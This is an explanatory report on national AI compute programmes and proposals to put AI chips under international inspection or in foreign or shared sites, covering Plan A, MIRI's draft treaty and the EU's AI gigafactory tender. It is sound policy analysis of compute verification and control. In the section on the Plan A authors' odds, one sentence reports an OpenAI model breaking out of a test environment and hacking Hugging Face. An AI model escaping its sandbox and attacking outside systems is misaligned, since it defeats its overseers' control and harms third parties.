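# National AI Computing Programmes and Proposals to Host AI Compute in Neutral or Shared Sites

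## What sovereign AI means and what hosting compute elsewhere would involve

Sovereign AI is a government's aim to have artificial intelligence, and the computing behind it, under its own control. Many governments now pay for AI data centres on their own soil to achieve this, and India and the European Union both have such programmes. Under some proposals for the international control of AI, states would do nearly the opposite and put their AI chips in neutral countries or under joint management. Whether a state could do both depends on what it means by control and on exactly what it would have to give up under the proposals.

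### Compute and where it stands

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) defines a data centre's compute capacity as its ability to perform computational tasks, measured in floating point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Most AI compute capacity comes from specialised chips called accelerators or GPUs. Because these chips differ in speed, analysts often express capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

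Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips work on parts of one calculation and constantly exchange results, so engineers pack them close together and join them with fast cables. Running a finished model is easier to spread over several sites, but a service with millions of users still needs many chips. All of these chips need cooling and steady electricity. S&P Global, a financial information company, considers access to energy a deciding factor in whether a country can build such capacity and at what cost.

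A large data centre is fixed and conspicuous, so the state where it stands, the host state, can regulate it, cut its power or send in police. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, expect states with AI compute on their territory to find it easier to make AI systems follow their rules than states without any. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, Lehdonvirta has also compared such states with oil producers, whose control of a critical resource gave them outsized influence abroad. Few countries are in that position. The United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by Nolan (2026) in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*.

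### What a state might mean by control

"Control" has no settled meaning in these debates. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, compares two common definitions of sovereign AI. The World Economic Forum's definition concerns reducing reliance on foreign technology by developing capabilities at home, while IBM's concerns a nation's or organisation's ability to control the technology it uses. A country that imported every component but controlled how they ran could meet IBM's definition but not the World Economic Forum's.

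*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three levels of sovereignty over compute alone: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the firms that supply the chips. Territory is the easiest to see and announce, but it establishes less sovereignty than it seems to.

The operator is the company that runs a data centre or sells cloud services from it, whether or not it owns the building. Its power comes largely from the control plane, the software that assigns machines to tasks, directs data and enforces the rules of use. In the big commercial clouds, the provider runs this software and customers have limited access to it. S&P Global concludes that whoever controls the control plane controls the infrastructure. If a foreign company controls it, a government may have a data centre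 within its borders but little say over what the machines do from hour to hour.

Sovereignty also depends on chip supply. Most AI chips in the public cloud come from Nvidia, an American company, and factories in Taiwan make the vast majority of them. A government with its own site and operator must still buy chips and replace them as they age, so an export restriction can stop it from expanding without affecting equipment already installed. The number of countries that count as sovereign therefore depends on how many of these levels the definition includes. According to ITPro, the Oxford study's highest level of sovereignty requires both compute on home territory and a home-owned cloud provider, and only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. The researchers add that their census covers large providers and leaves out smaller local ones.

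Models are a separate matter, as an episode in June 2026 showed. The US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that the US Commerce Department later lifted the controls and access began to return on 1 July. Many European politicians took the order as evidence that Washington could switch off their AI at will. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, disputes this reading on the grounds that Americans lost access too and that the order probably singled out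 foreigners only because export control was the legal tool available.

On either reading, the order took effect through the company that held the models. A French data centre with French-owned chips would not have kept Fable 5 running, though it could have run a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) French organisations already held. Domestic compute protects a country against this kind of cut-off only if the country also has a model to run on it.

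Few governments try to control every part of their AI systems. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, contrasts a "harder" sovereignty, in which every component is domestic, with a "softer" one, in which a government keeps some strategic control over its dependencies. The paper judges the hard version unfeasible for most countries and warns that the soft version may give a false sense of security because vendors keep the real leverage. The Trump administration's usage is softer still. According to Continental Currents' *What Does Sovereignty Mean, Anyway?*, the administration applies the term to countries that configure and run AI on their own terms while relying on American chips, leading models and cloud infrastructure.

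*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which is formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access, from operational sovereignty, which is the practical ability to observe what the infrastructure is doing and to act on it. A state can have either without the other.

### Two grounds for legal authority

International law recognises several grounds for state jurisdiction, and two matter most for data centres. The territorial principle gives a state jurisdiction over conduct that occurs in its territory or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle gives it jurisdiction over its nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. Richardson and colleagues, who reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States, call the operator a jurisdictional "hook" through which its home government can exercise authority over a facility in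 another state.

The two claims often overlap. A server in Germany that an American company administers, for example, can be subject to American legal process as well as German law, according to S&P Global. The best-known statute of this type is the CLOUD Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018 while the Supreme Court was considering whether a US warrant could compel Microsoft to hand over data held abroad. The Act settled the question by changing the law, and the Court then declared the case moot, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*. The section that the Act added to the US Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, requires providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are. The US Department of Justice maintains in *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy,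 and the Rule of Law Around the World* that this only made explicit a long-established principle, which other countries also apply.

The CLOUD Act covers the disclosure of data and gives no general power to decide what a foreign data centre may compute. A government that wanted such a power over its companies' sites abroad would need another law, such as export control. Even with a legal claim, a government may not have control, because Richardson and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. If two governments give the same operator contradictory orders, both can put pressure on it, one through police at the site and the other through its authority over the company's headquarters.

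### Why governments build at home

Governments and their advisers offer four main reasons for domestic compute.

- **Fear of being cut off.** After the June 2026 order Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, described AI that rests on other countries' models and computing power as "an infrastructure that others can unplug", in remarks that Rennolds (2026) collected in *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models*.
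- **Secrecy.** For the most sensitive work, S&P Global suggests, machines that a trusted national body runs on its own premises may be the only way to full sovereignty.
- **Jobs and industry.** CSET lists the protection of domestic industries, trade and labour among the aims that lead states to invest in their own AI infrastructure.
- **Legal duties on data.** Privacy law can restrict the transfer of personal data abroad, and rules for finance, health and government often require local storage or processing.

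### Four ways to site a data centre

Take an invented country, Arland, which is rich enough to buy 20,000 AI chips but makes none. It has four broad choices.

Arland can build the site at home under its own law alone. An Arlandic company runs the machines, and no foreign official has a right to enter. Arland decides who uses the chips and can keep every detail secret, but it still depends on a foreign supplier for replacements. If it hires an American operator because no local firm has the skill, the United States gains a claim to jurisdiction under the nationality principle, and the site is no longer under Arland's law alone.

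Arland could also build the same site at home and open it to inspectors. The site would then be what treaties call a declared facility, one that a state has reported to an international body or a treaty partner and opened to monitoring. Inspectors might count the chips, compare the number with Arland's declaration, and examine records for signs of a training run above some agreed size. The operator could do part of this work, since Richardson and colleagues list record-keeping and verifying AI companies' commitments among its possible roles. Arland would keep the chips and the use of them but give up some secrecy. How much depends on whether the inspectors can do their job without seeing its models or data. Arland could also expel the inspectors and keep the chips, leaving the other parties unable to monitor the site.

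A third choice is to put the chips in a neighbouring country, Belmark, under an agreement that Arlandic law or immunity covers them. This arrangement is called a digital embassy, and the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) presents it as an emerging option for sovereign AI. Belmark promises not to search the machines or demand the data, and so agrees not to use part of the authority that the territorial principle gives it. But Belmark's grid still powers the site, and if the two countries fell out, Arland would have a treaty but no police there to enforce it. Some proposals therefore look for a neutral host, meaning a state that rivals accept because it is allied with neither of them, or because they think it is unlikely to seize the site.

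The last choice is a shared site, sometimes called an enclave, which Arland would run jointly with other states or hand to an international body. Its founding agreement would have to settle who may run what, how the members vote, who can order a shutdown and who gets the chips if the arrangement breaks up. Arland and the other members would all lose the power to act alone. Arland could in principle host the site itself, but its partners would then have to worry about Arlandic police, much as Arland would worry about Belmark's.

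### Relocation, in-place inspection and capacity sharing

Proposals for international control can include three different demands on a state. Relocation means moving its chips, or building its future capacity, outside its territory. In-place inspection means letting outsiders monitor chips that stay where they are. Capacity sharing means guaranteeing other states use of a data centre, which need not involve moving anything. The test for each programme and proposal is which of these demands the state's existing commitments rule out.

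| Arrangement | Do the chips leave Arland? | Can outsiders inspect them? | Do other states have guaranteed use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home, domestic law alone | No | No | Only if Arland grants it by contract |
| At home, open to inspectors | No | Yes | Only if Arland grants it by contract |
| Abroad, under Arland's law | Yes | Only if Arland agrees | Only if Arland grants it by contract |
| Joint control | Depends on the host | Usually, at least for members | Usually, for members |

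The digital embassy row is the one most likely to mislead. The immunity that protects Arland's data from Belmark could also keep inspectors out, so moving the chips abroad may be a smaller concession to international oversight than it sounds. Other countries would learn more about what Arland was doing from a site at home with inspectors in it.

Each reason for building at home weighs more heavily against some of the three demands than others. A government that wants construction work and a local industry has reason to refuse relocation but little reason to refuse inspectors. One that wants secrecy will object to inspection first. The effect of legal duties on data depends on their wording. A rule that data must stay on national territory excludes a site in Belmark, while a rule that data must stay under national jurisdiction might permit a digital embassy. Relocation is also easier to accept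 for capacity that has not been built yet, because nobody has to dismantle a working data centre or justify an empty building to voters.

Capacity sharing has more support among politicians than the other two demands might suggest. Nolan reported that after the June 2026 order, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, called for the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* lists offshore compute through regional partnerships as an option for a national strategy, alongside sovereign supercomputers and deals with cloud providers. Sharing is difficult because compute is scarce. Arland's own researchers and companies cannot use the hours it guarantees to a partner, and a government that built the site for fear of being cut off may be reluctant to promise those hours in advance.

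## Proposals to place AI chips in third countries or jointly controlled sites

Four recent proposals for controlling AI internationally differ in how they would treat a country's chips. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecasts, would have the United States and China build their new data centres abroad, each within the other's reach. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at everything), has drafted an agreement that would leave large data centres where they are but open them to inspectors. A June 2025 paper on verification favours concentrating compute in fewer countries. Researchers at Oxford University have proposed a mutually verified data centre, which rival states would both trust to check claims about their computing.

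All four proposals involve some form of inspection. Moving chips across a border is much less important in most of them, and the AI Futures Project would accept a technical substitute for moving them.

| Proposal | Do chips leave the country? | Can outsiders inspect them? | Do other states have guaranteed use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2040: Plan A | Existing chips can stay; new data centres go abroad, unless kill switches replace this | Yes | Access to the AI models; a share of the sites is open to negotiation |
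| MIRI's draft agreement | No, though small clusters move to larger sites | Yes | No |
| Concentrating compute internationally | Yes, for countries that do not host it | Yes | Only under separate terms |
| Mutually verified data centre | No | Yes, through confidential checks | No |

### Plan A's controls on chips

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario that the group offers as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group wants the deal to include all major world powers, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

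Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the agreement's main controls in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and make sure they all go to data centres that the other side can audit.

Alexander expects new chips to be easy to control because only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The two governments would tell these firms to supply only licensed customers, and auditors in the factories would check where the chips went.

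Existing chips are slightly harder to find. Most are in data centres that each use as much electricity as a power station produces, and investigators could use sales records to look for the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that these methods would locate 98.5% of existing chips. In a country with two million chips, the missing 1.5% would be 30,000, more than the 20,000 that the invented country of Arland planned to use in its programme. The group calculates that a secret project with the missing chips would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems and progress becomes very fast.

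Alexander calls the licensed data centres "whitesites" and writes that the governments would relocate chips to them. An audited site can stand on its owner's territory, so the chips need not leave the country. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, discussed Plan A in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2026. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, summarised the plan's treatment of existing compute as public declarations of where the chips are, followed by mutual inspection. Plan A therefore depends on inspecting chips already in use within the countries that hold them.

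Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the new research data centres would have monitors from the United States, China and perhaps countries such as Singapore and Switzerland. Companies would publish records of all the training and research they did there. Data centres that only answer customers' requests would stay private, but engineers would limit the speed of the connections between their chips, which would make training models there extremely inefficient.

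### Why Canada and Mongolia

Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticises a plan to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Kokotajlo names the same two countries in both interviews, but says the plan covers only data centres built after the deal. He also told 80,000 Hours that the group is not firmly committed to Canada.

The proposal treats new sites differently because the world's compute would keep growing while the deal lasted. If the deal then collapsed, both countries could race towards superintelligence with ten or even a hundred times as many chips as before. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that ten times more compute makes AI research about three times faster. The proposal would therefore let each side eliminate the other's new capacity, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. Canada borders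 the United States and Mongolia borders China, so each power could quickly take over its rival's sites. Kokotajlo expects that the owners would destroy their own chips first to prevent their capture.

This is almost the opposite of looking for a neutral host. China would build in Canada, a military ally of the United States, because American forces could reach the machines there.

Limiting the scheme to new data centres also makes it sound milder than it is, because in a fast-growing industry a government that placed only its future capacity abroad would still end up with nearly all its compute there. If China put all its new capacity in Canada, 90% of its compute would be abroad once its total had grown tenfold, and 99% after hundredfold growth.

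Kokotajlo does not think the foreign sites are essential. One alternative is a kill switch that would require each country's chips to receive a regular code from the other country to keep working. He recommends using both because critics disagree about which is less realistic. Some cannot imagine the United States building in Mongolia, while others doubt that politicians would trust a switch that someone might hack. He told 80,000 Hours that either method might be enough by itself, and told Lawfare that Plan A could go ahead without any such safeguard, though at greater risk.

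Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has suggested a version that needs no foreign hosts. Governments would stop the construction of new data centres but let companies keep improving their software. If the deal collapsed, nobody would have extra chips ready for a race, and producing them would take time. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but prefers his own version. One reason is that governments can destroy chips but cannot make people forget an algorithm. He also thinks the safest ways to build AI may turn out to be inefficient, so developers would need the additional compute. A country with a national AI programme might find Davidson's version harsher than Plan A, since it could not build new data centres anywhere.

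### What the hosts would be accepting

Friedman objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as "strategically convenient geography rather than sovereign actors". He makes a similar point about Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union, some of which have leverage over the chip supply. All of them would bargain for technology, exemptions and security guarantees. He thinks Plan A takes the success of these negotiations for granted when it calls worldwide participation "surprisingly easy".

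Rodriguez raised much the same problem with Kokotajlo, saying that if she were Canadian, she might well protest against a huge building programme by a potentially hostile power. Kokotajlo answered that if Canada refuses, the negotiators should choose a country that is willing. He expects several to volunteer, because hosting would bring them money and influence. Mongolia, for example, has no AI industry and may fear that it will miss the benefits of AI. In exchange for its land, it could ask to see what happens inside the data centres or to own some of them, though Kokotajlo leaves the terms to diplomats.

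This answers part of the objection. Governments already compete for data centres, and a country with little compute could gain a great deal from a stake in a large one. Kokotajlo also recognises that hosts would have real power, because they too could destroy machines on their territory. He thinks negotiations over who may destroy what could plausibly break down.

However, jobs and part-ownership compensate a country for hosting a data centre, and Plan A would also expose it to foreign military intervention. In an emergency, American forces might enter Canada to take over Chinese property, or Chinese forces might enter Mongolia to take over American property. If the host consented in advance, it would give a powerful neighbour a standing right to intervene. Without that consent, the seizure would be an attack on its territory. Kokotajlo calls the result relatively bloodless, but he is comparing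 it with missile strikes on the American or Chinese mainland. The host would bear this new danger, while the two great powers would get most of the benefit.

Hosts would also have little formal say in how the powers used the sites. According to *Introducing Plan A*, other countries would join the regime as observers with less than a full vote. They would follow the rules in return for access to AI, a share of the wealth and data centres on their territory. Alexander adds that their participation is not strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. That may be true of building AI, but the siting scheme would still need other countries to host the data centres.

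*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, identifies a broader gap in Plan A, which has no procedure for settling disputes between governments. In one episode of the scenario, American regulators want to ban a line of research that Chinese regulators consider safe, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. The critic doubts that a state would expose so much of its economy to a rival without knowing how they would resolve disagreements. A voting rule might not help, because two members who disagree cannot form a majority and neither is likely to let a third country break the tie.

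A commenter writing as one of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The commenter thought openness about research would improve on the present situation even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose. This is a reasonable defence of inspection, because inspection makes disputes visible earlier, but a weaker defence of building abroad, because the host and the owner would need to know in advance who could give orders to the site.

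### Chinese self-reliance

China would have to give up its long-standing aim of technological self-reliance to accept the siting scheme. Friedman writes that the Communist Party regards self-reliance as essential to the regime's security, economic development and military modernisation. He describes official policy as combining support for international AI safety with strong commitments to sovereignty and domestic capacity. He argues that Chinese leaders might fully understand the dangers of advanced AI and still prefer a weaker system they control to a stronger one under international management.

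China's pursuit of self-reliance is a stronger objection to some parts of Plan A than to others. China could fill a Canadian data centre with Chinese chips and run Chinese models on them, so its chip designers and AI companies might lose little. But China would lose control over the machines, because Canada would supply the electricity and the police, and American troops would be across the border. As new capacity accumulated there, China would come to depend on foreign territory for most of its computing, after years of reducing its dependence on foreign technology.

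The kill switch would not avoid the problem. China could keep its data centres at home, but they would stop working if Washington stopped sending the code, which would make them infrastructure "that others can unplug", in Édouard Philippe's phrase.

Inspecting data centres inside China would conflict with fewer parts of Chinese policy than placing chips abroad. American auditors in a Chinese data centre would not prevent China from making chips or training models. They would, however, learn things that the Party wants to keep secret, and Friedman thinks China is poorly suited to independent audits or truthful disclosure of military-linked work. He still considers some limited inspection worth pursuing, and his list of useful measures includes managed access to declared civilian data centres, advance notifications and common tests for particular catastrophic capabilities, but he sees no comparable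 use for foreign sites.

Plan A's supporters reply that China has a strong reason to want a deal. Alexander argues that China is losing the race, so an agreement that enforced a tie would be in its favour. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether Chinese leaders see their position that way. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China is ahead in electricity generation, batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies. A rising power may not believe it needs one of the most intrusive agreements in history to avoid decline. The commenter writing as an author accepted that the case for China joining becomes much weaker if China catches up or does not see a gap of a few months as dangerous. The United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because the side falling behind usually does.

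Equal status may matter as much to China as the risk. In *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz relays a commentator's view that China might accept parity with the United States but would reject a deal that made American superiority permanent. Mowshowitz suspects that if this is right, no terms would satisfy both governments. He adds that many agreements looked impossible until the parties signed them.

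These replies mostly concern whether China would want any deal at all. The siting scheme's own inducement is reciprocity, since China would gain the same leverage over American data centres in Mongolia as the United States would over Chinese ones in Canada. But a pair of kill switches would provide that too, and mutual inspection would give each side most of the warning it needs without foreign sites or kill switches. Self-reliance therefore looks like a strong objection to the Canadian sites but a weaker one to audits. Friedman's account is an outsider's reading of Chinese interests, so it cannot establish what Beijing would accept under pressure.

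The US government would also have objections. Private companies own the American data centres, Congress controls spending and legislation, and the courts decide property disputes. Friedman argues that a president could not simply order an industry to build its next generation of data centres in Mongolia.

### The authors' own odds

Plan A's authors do not expect governments to adopt it. Friedman reports that their individual estimates of the chance range from 3% to 15%. The summary of the 80,000 Hours interview gives 5–20%, but for Plan A "or something like it", which covers more outcomes. In August, Lawfare's interviewer said that Kokotajlo had raised his own estimate from 15% to 18%. He raised it after an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face.

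The estimates of collapse are closer together. According to Friedman, the authors put the chance that the agreement fails or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. A commenter on Mowshowitz's article, writing as a member of the team, put it nearer 50% for the period before 2040. With a 15% chance of adoption and a 48% chance of failure afterwards, the chance of a deal that lasts ten years without serious impairment is about 8%. The chance of such a deal that also includes data centres in Canada and Mongolia must be lower, because the authors would accept other safeguards.

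Kokotajlo's main answer to doubts about feasibility is that nobody knows what politicians will accept after AI has transformed the economy. He told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington understand what is possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible in a few years. That is a fair reason not to dismiss an international deal, but it gives no particular support to this choice of sites.

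### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft would restrict AI more severely than Plan A but move fewer chips. Under Article V, on chip consolidation, states would bring any set of interconnected AI chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, where their own authorities and a new international agency would monitor them. The draft aims to place the vast majority of AI chips under such monitoring.

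Under consolidation, a company with a large data centre would keep the building and the chips in it, and inspectors would visit to confirm that the chips were switched off, doing work unrelated to AI, or doing permitted AI work such as running old models. A university with 40 chips in a basement, however, might have to send them to a larger data centre and use them over the internet. The drafters do not think this would be too burdensome, because cloud customers already work this way.

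The limit of 16 is based partly on how long that many chips would take to reach the draft's training thresholds. The drafters assume that each H100 runs at half its maximum speed with low-precision numbers, or about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so sixteen perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>. At that rate, a training run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations, where oversight begins, takes 7.3 days, and one of 10<sup>24</sup>, where prohibition begins, takes two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore reach the oversight threshold but would find it impractical to reach the prohibited level. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident.

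A lower limit would catch more activity but would be harder to enforce. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is difficult to hide because of its size and electricity use, and intelligence services can probably find sites of 10,000. The drafters are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. One variant would start with the largest sites, giving states ten days to declare those above 100,000 and another 30 days for those above 10,000. This would suit an inspectorate that was still growing, but would also give a dishonest government more time to hide its smaller clusters.

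Domestic authorities would do much of the searching. They could examine sales records, interview technicians and require owners to register their chips, while international inspectors watched. A government could, however, sabotage its own search to protect a secret project. Other articles of the draft address this risk through intelligence gathering and short-notice inspections. Moving known chips abroad would not solve the problem, because the dangerous chips would be the undeclared ones.

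Even the limited movement of small clusters might be temporary. The drafters favour consolidation because current chips lack the security features needed for reliable remote monitoring. They cite an estimate that fully developing these features would take two to five years, and they think engineers could adapt existing chips in one to two years if authorities were already tracking them. Once chips have these features, a university with 40 of them might be able to keep them on site.

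Under the draft, a national AI programme would keep its site, owner and operator but lose much of its freedom to decide what the chips do. Arland could keep all 20,000 chips on its own soil and under an Arlandic company, but it could not use them to train a new leading model. The agreement might be tolerable if Arland wanted construction jobs or a reliable way to run models it already had, but the ban on training would defeat the programme's purpose if Arland wanted to develop advanced AI of its own.

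### Concentrating compute in fewer countries

The June 2025 verification paper favours international concentration of compute because fewer countries would then need to take part in an agreement, although its authors doubt that this is politically feasible. An agreement on large-scale AI has to include every state with enough chips on its territory to do what the agreement forbids. If only four states have that many chips, rather than 40, negotiators have fewer governments to persuade, fewer governments can refuse to admit inspectors, and inspectors have fewer sites to visit.

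National AI programmes make it harder to concentrate compute in a few sites, because each sufficiently large sovereign data centre adds a government that must consent to the agreement. That government would probably object less to inspectors than to giving up the site, particularly if it had built the site to avoid dependence on foreign compute. Concentration therefore simplifies verification but requires most countries to make the concession they are least willing to make. Countries without sites would have good reason to demand guaranteed use of the remaining ones, so concentrating compute abroad would also require sharing capacity.

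A single joint project would concentrate chips the most, with rivals putting their training chips in one place and working there side by side. Its supporters often compare it with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that its member states run together. Monitoring would be easier than under Plan A because there would be one site and every member would have people there. Companies could also prove that they were obeying the rules without publishing their methods to the whole world, which matters if some of those methods are dangerous.

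The difficulties would be in management rather than inspection. Members would have to agree on what to train and how to settle disputes, and each would be tempted to use new techniques in a secret project at home. Physical control of the site would also be extremely valuable, so choosing the host could be as contentious as any of the rules. If there were sites in several countries, a member that lost access to one would still have others.

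### Checking claims without revealing secrets

A government that allows inspections at home doesn't have to move its chips, but the inspections can still expose a great deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises this concern about Plan A, under which governments could tap the optical cables in data centres and read the traffic. Only a small part of the world's compute, up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, would come with a firm promise to keep no record of users' requests. The critic argues that if most businesses and political campaigns relied on AI, governments could use the taps to watch almost everything. The commenter writing as an author replied that Plan A would still work if a much larger share of compute were private. Friedman adds that each side would have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying.

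Oxford's mutually verified data centre is meant to let rival states check claims about each other's computing without seeing the confidential evidence behind them. The rivals would jointly examine the building and its equipment, so that each could trust the results and neither could use the machines to steal information. A state could then submit its evidence, and the other side would learn only whether it supported the state's claim.

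Suppose Arland declares that its 20,000 chips spent March answering customers' requests. It could keep sealed records of the work, and the inspectors could choose some at random. The shared data centre would repeat those computations and compare the results with the records. If they matched, the inspectors would receive a simple confirmation, and Arland's models and its customers' data would stay secret.

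Such a centre could be small because it would not have to repeat everything. If it reran one-thousandth of the work done on Arland's chips, about 20 similar chips could keep up. A small random sample can be enough to detect false records. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and inspectors test *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 1% of the records false and 300 tests, the chance is about 95%. Some checks would need more equipment, because the machines running a very large model must have enough memory to hold it.

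The method can test a state's claims about its declared chips, but it cannot find chips the state has hidden. Arland would also need a way to prove that its sealed records came from the chips in question and that it had not invented them afterwards. Much of the technology for this kind of monitoring is immature. Friedman notes that Plan A's own assessment of verification lists core work on physical inspection and reliable reporting as not started or behind schedule.

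The centre could be in one of the rival countries or in a third country. It is small, so a neutral host is much easier to imagine for it than for Plan A's data centres. The host would not need to supply a power station's worth of electricity, and the centre would hold too few chips for the host to gain much by seizing them. The host could still try to spy on the evidence or interfere with the results, so both sides would need staff on the site and a way to detect tampering. If the host closed the centre, the rivals would be unable to run checks until they built another, but each would still have its own chips at home.

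## The European Union's AI gigafactories

The European Union is asking companies to build up to seven very large AI data centres, which it calls AI gigafactories, on its territory. The EU and its member states would spend up to €10 billion on computing time there, and they expect this to attract at least €20 billion of private investment. In early December 2026, bidding was still open after several extensions, and the EU had not chosen any winners.

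The gigafactory programme already has a legal basis and detailed tender terms, while Plan A and MIRI's draft agreement are only proposals. These rules specify where the chips must be located, who may run and use them, and who may see the records, so they show fairly precisely where the programme would conflict with international control of AI.

### From the action plan to the call

The European Commission, the EU's executive, launched its AI Continent Action Plan on 9 April 2025. Europe already had a network of "AI factories", supercomputing centres that help researchers and small companies use AI, but even the best of them could develop mainly mid-sized models. The plan's gigafactories would handle very large models, from training to everyday use by customers.

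The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) runs the programme. The EU and participating countries use this body to buy supercomputers together. EuroHPC's founding law did not give it an adequate basis for such projects, so EU governments amended the law in January 2026 through *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*.

The plan changed considerably before the call opened. EuroHPC JU's early draft slides described sites with more than 100,000 advanced AI processors each. In December 2025 the plan was for five sites, and the Commission expected to open the call in January or February, according to Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’ reality*. The call opened on 30 July 2026 with up to seven sites, four of which need only 75,000 processors. The Commission originally wanted to invest €20 billion, according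 to the Czech journalist Sedlák's *Sliby vs. realita*, but public funding now totals €10 billion, including national money. More countries could therefore have a gigafactory, but each site would receive less public support.

Bids were due on 12 November 2026. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December because it had received none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids by October is only weak evidence that companies had lost interest, since bidders for a contract this large have little reason to submit weeks early.

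On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline for bids on the four smaller sites to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and commit their money. The change also voided every draft and bid already in the system. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that by the end of November EuroHPC had also extended the deadline for the three larger sites to 30 December so that bidders could finish their proposals.

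Jan Kavalírek, who works on the gigafactory bid of the Czech company České Radiokomunikace, told Sedlák that another unexpected postponement did not look very professional and that Europe needed action instead of more paperwork.

The Commission still expects to announce awards in early 2027 and to see construction start that year. A panel of experts will have little time to evaluate bids for the smaller sites, because those bids may arrive as late as 4 February. Winners must open within 18 months of signing their contracts, so a consortium that signed in March 2027 could open as late as September 2028.

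### Chips and money

The minimum sizes come from EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), which count chips in H100-equivalents.

| | Medium-scale site | Large-scale site |
|---|---|---|
| Planned number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money at opening, per project | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money for expansion, per project | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
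| Minimum power for computing after expansion | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |

If all seven projects go ahead at the minimum size, they will open with a combined 220,000 H100-equivalents and expand to 600,000. The larger figures follow from the regulation, under which a gigafactory should have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful AI factory. That is currently JUPITER in Germany, which EuroHPC puts at about 24,000 H100-equivalents. Three to four times that is 72,000 to 96,000, close to the minimums in the tender.

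The number of physical chips could be much lower. EuroHPC's formula for comparing chips starts with *C*, the speed at which a chip calculates in a given number format, and *M*, an estimate of the speed that its memory can sustain. The chip's score for that format is

*P* = 1 / (1/*M* + 1/*C*),

so a fast processor with slow memory scores poorly. EuroHPC then takes a weighted sum over several formats, from 32-bit numbers down to 4-bit ones, and divides it by the H100's total of 501.08. The 4-bit formats carry 22.5% of the weight. The H100 scores nothing on them because it does not support them, while many newer chips do. With Nvidia's published figures for the B200, a later chip, the formula gives a score slightly above three. A site could therefore meet a requirement for 75,000 H100-equivalents with fewer than 25,000 B200s.

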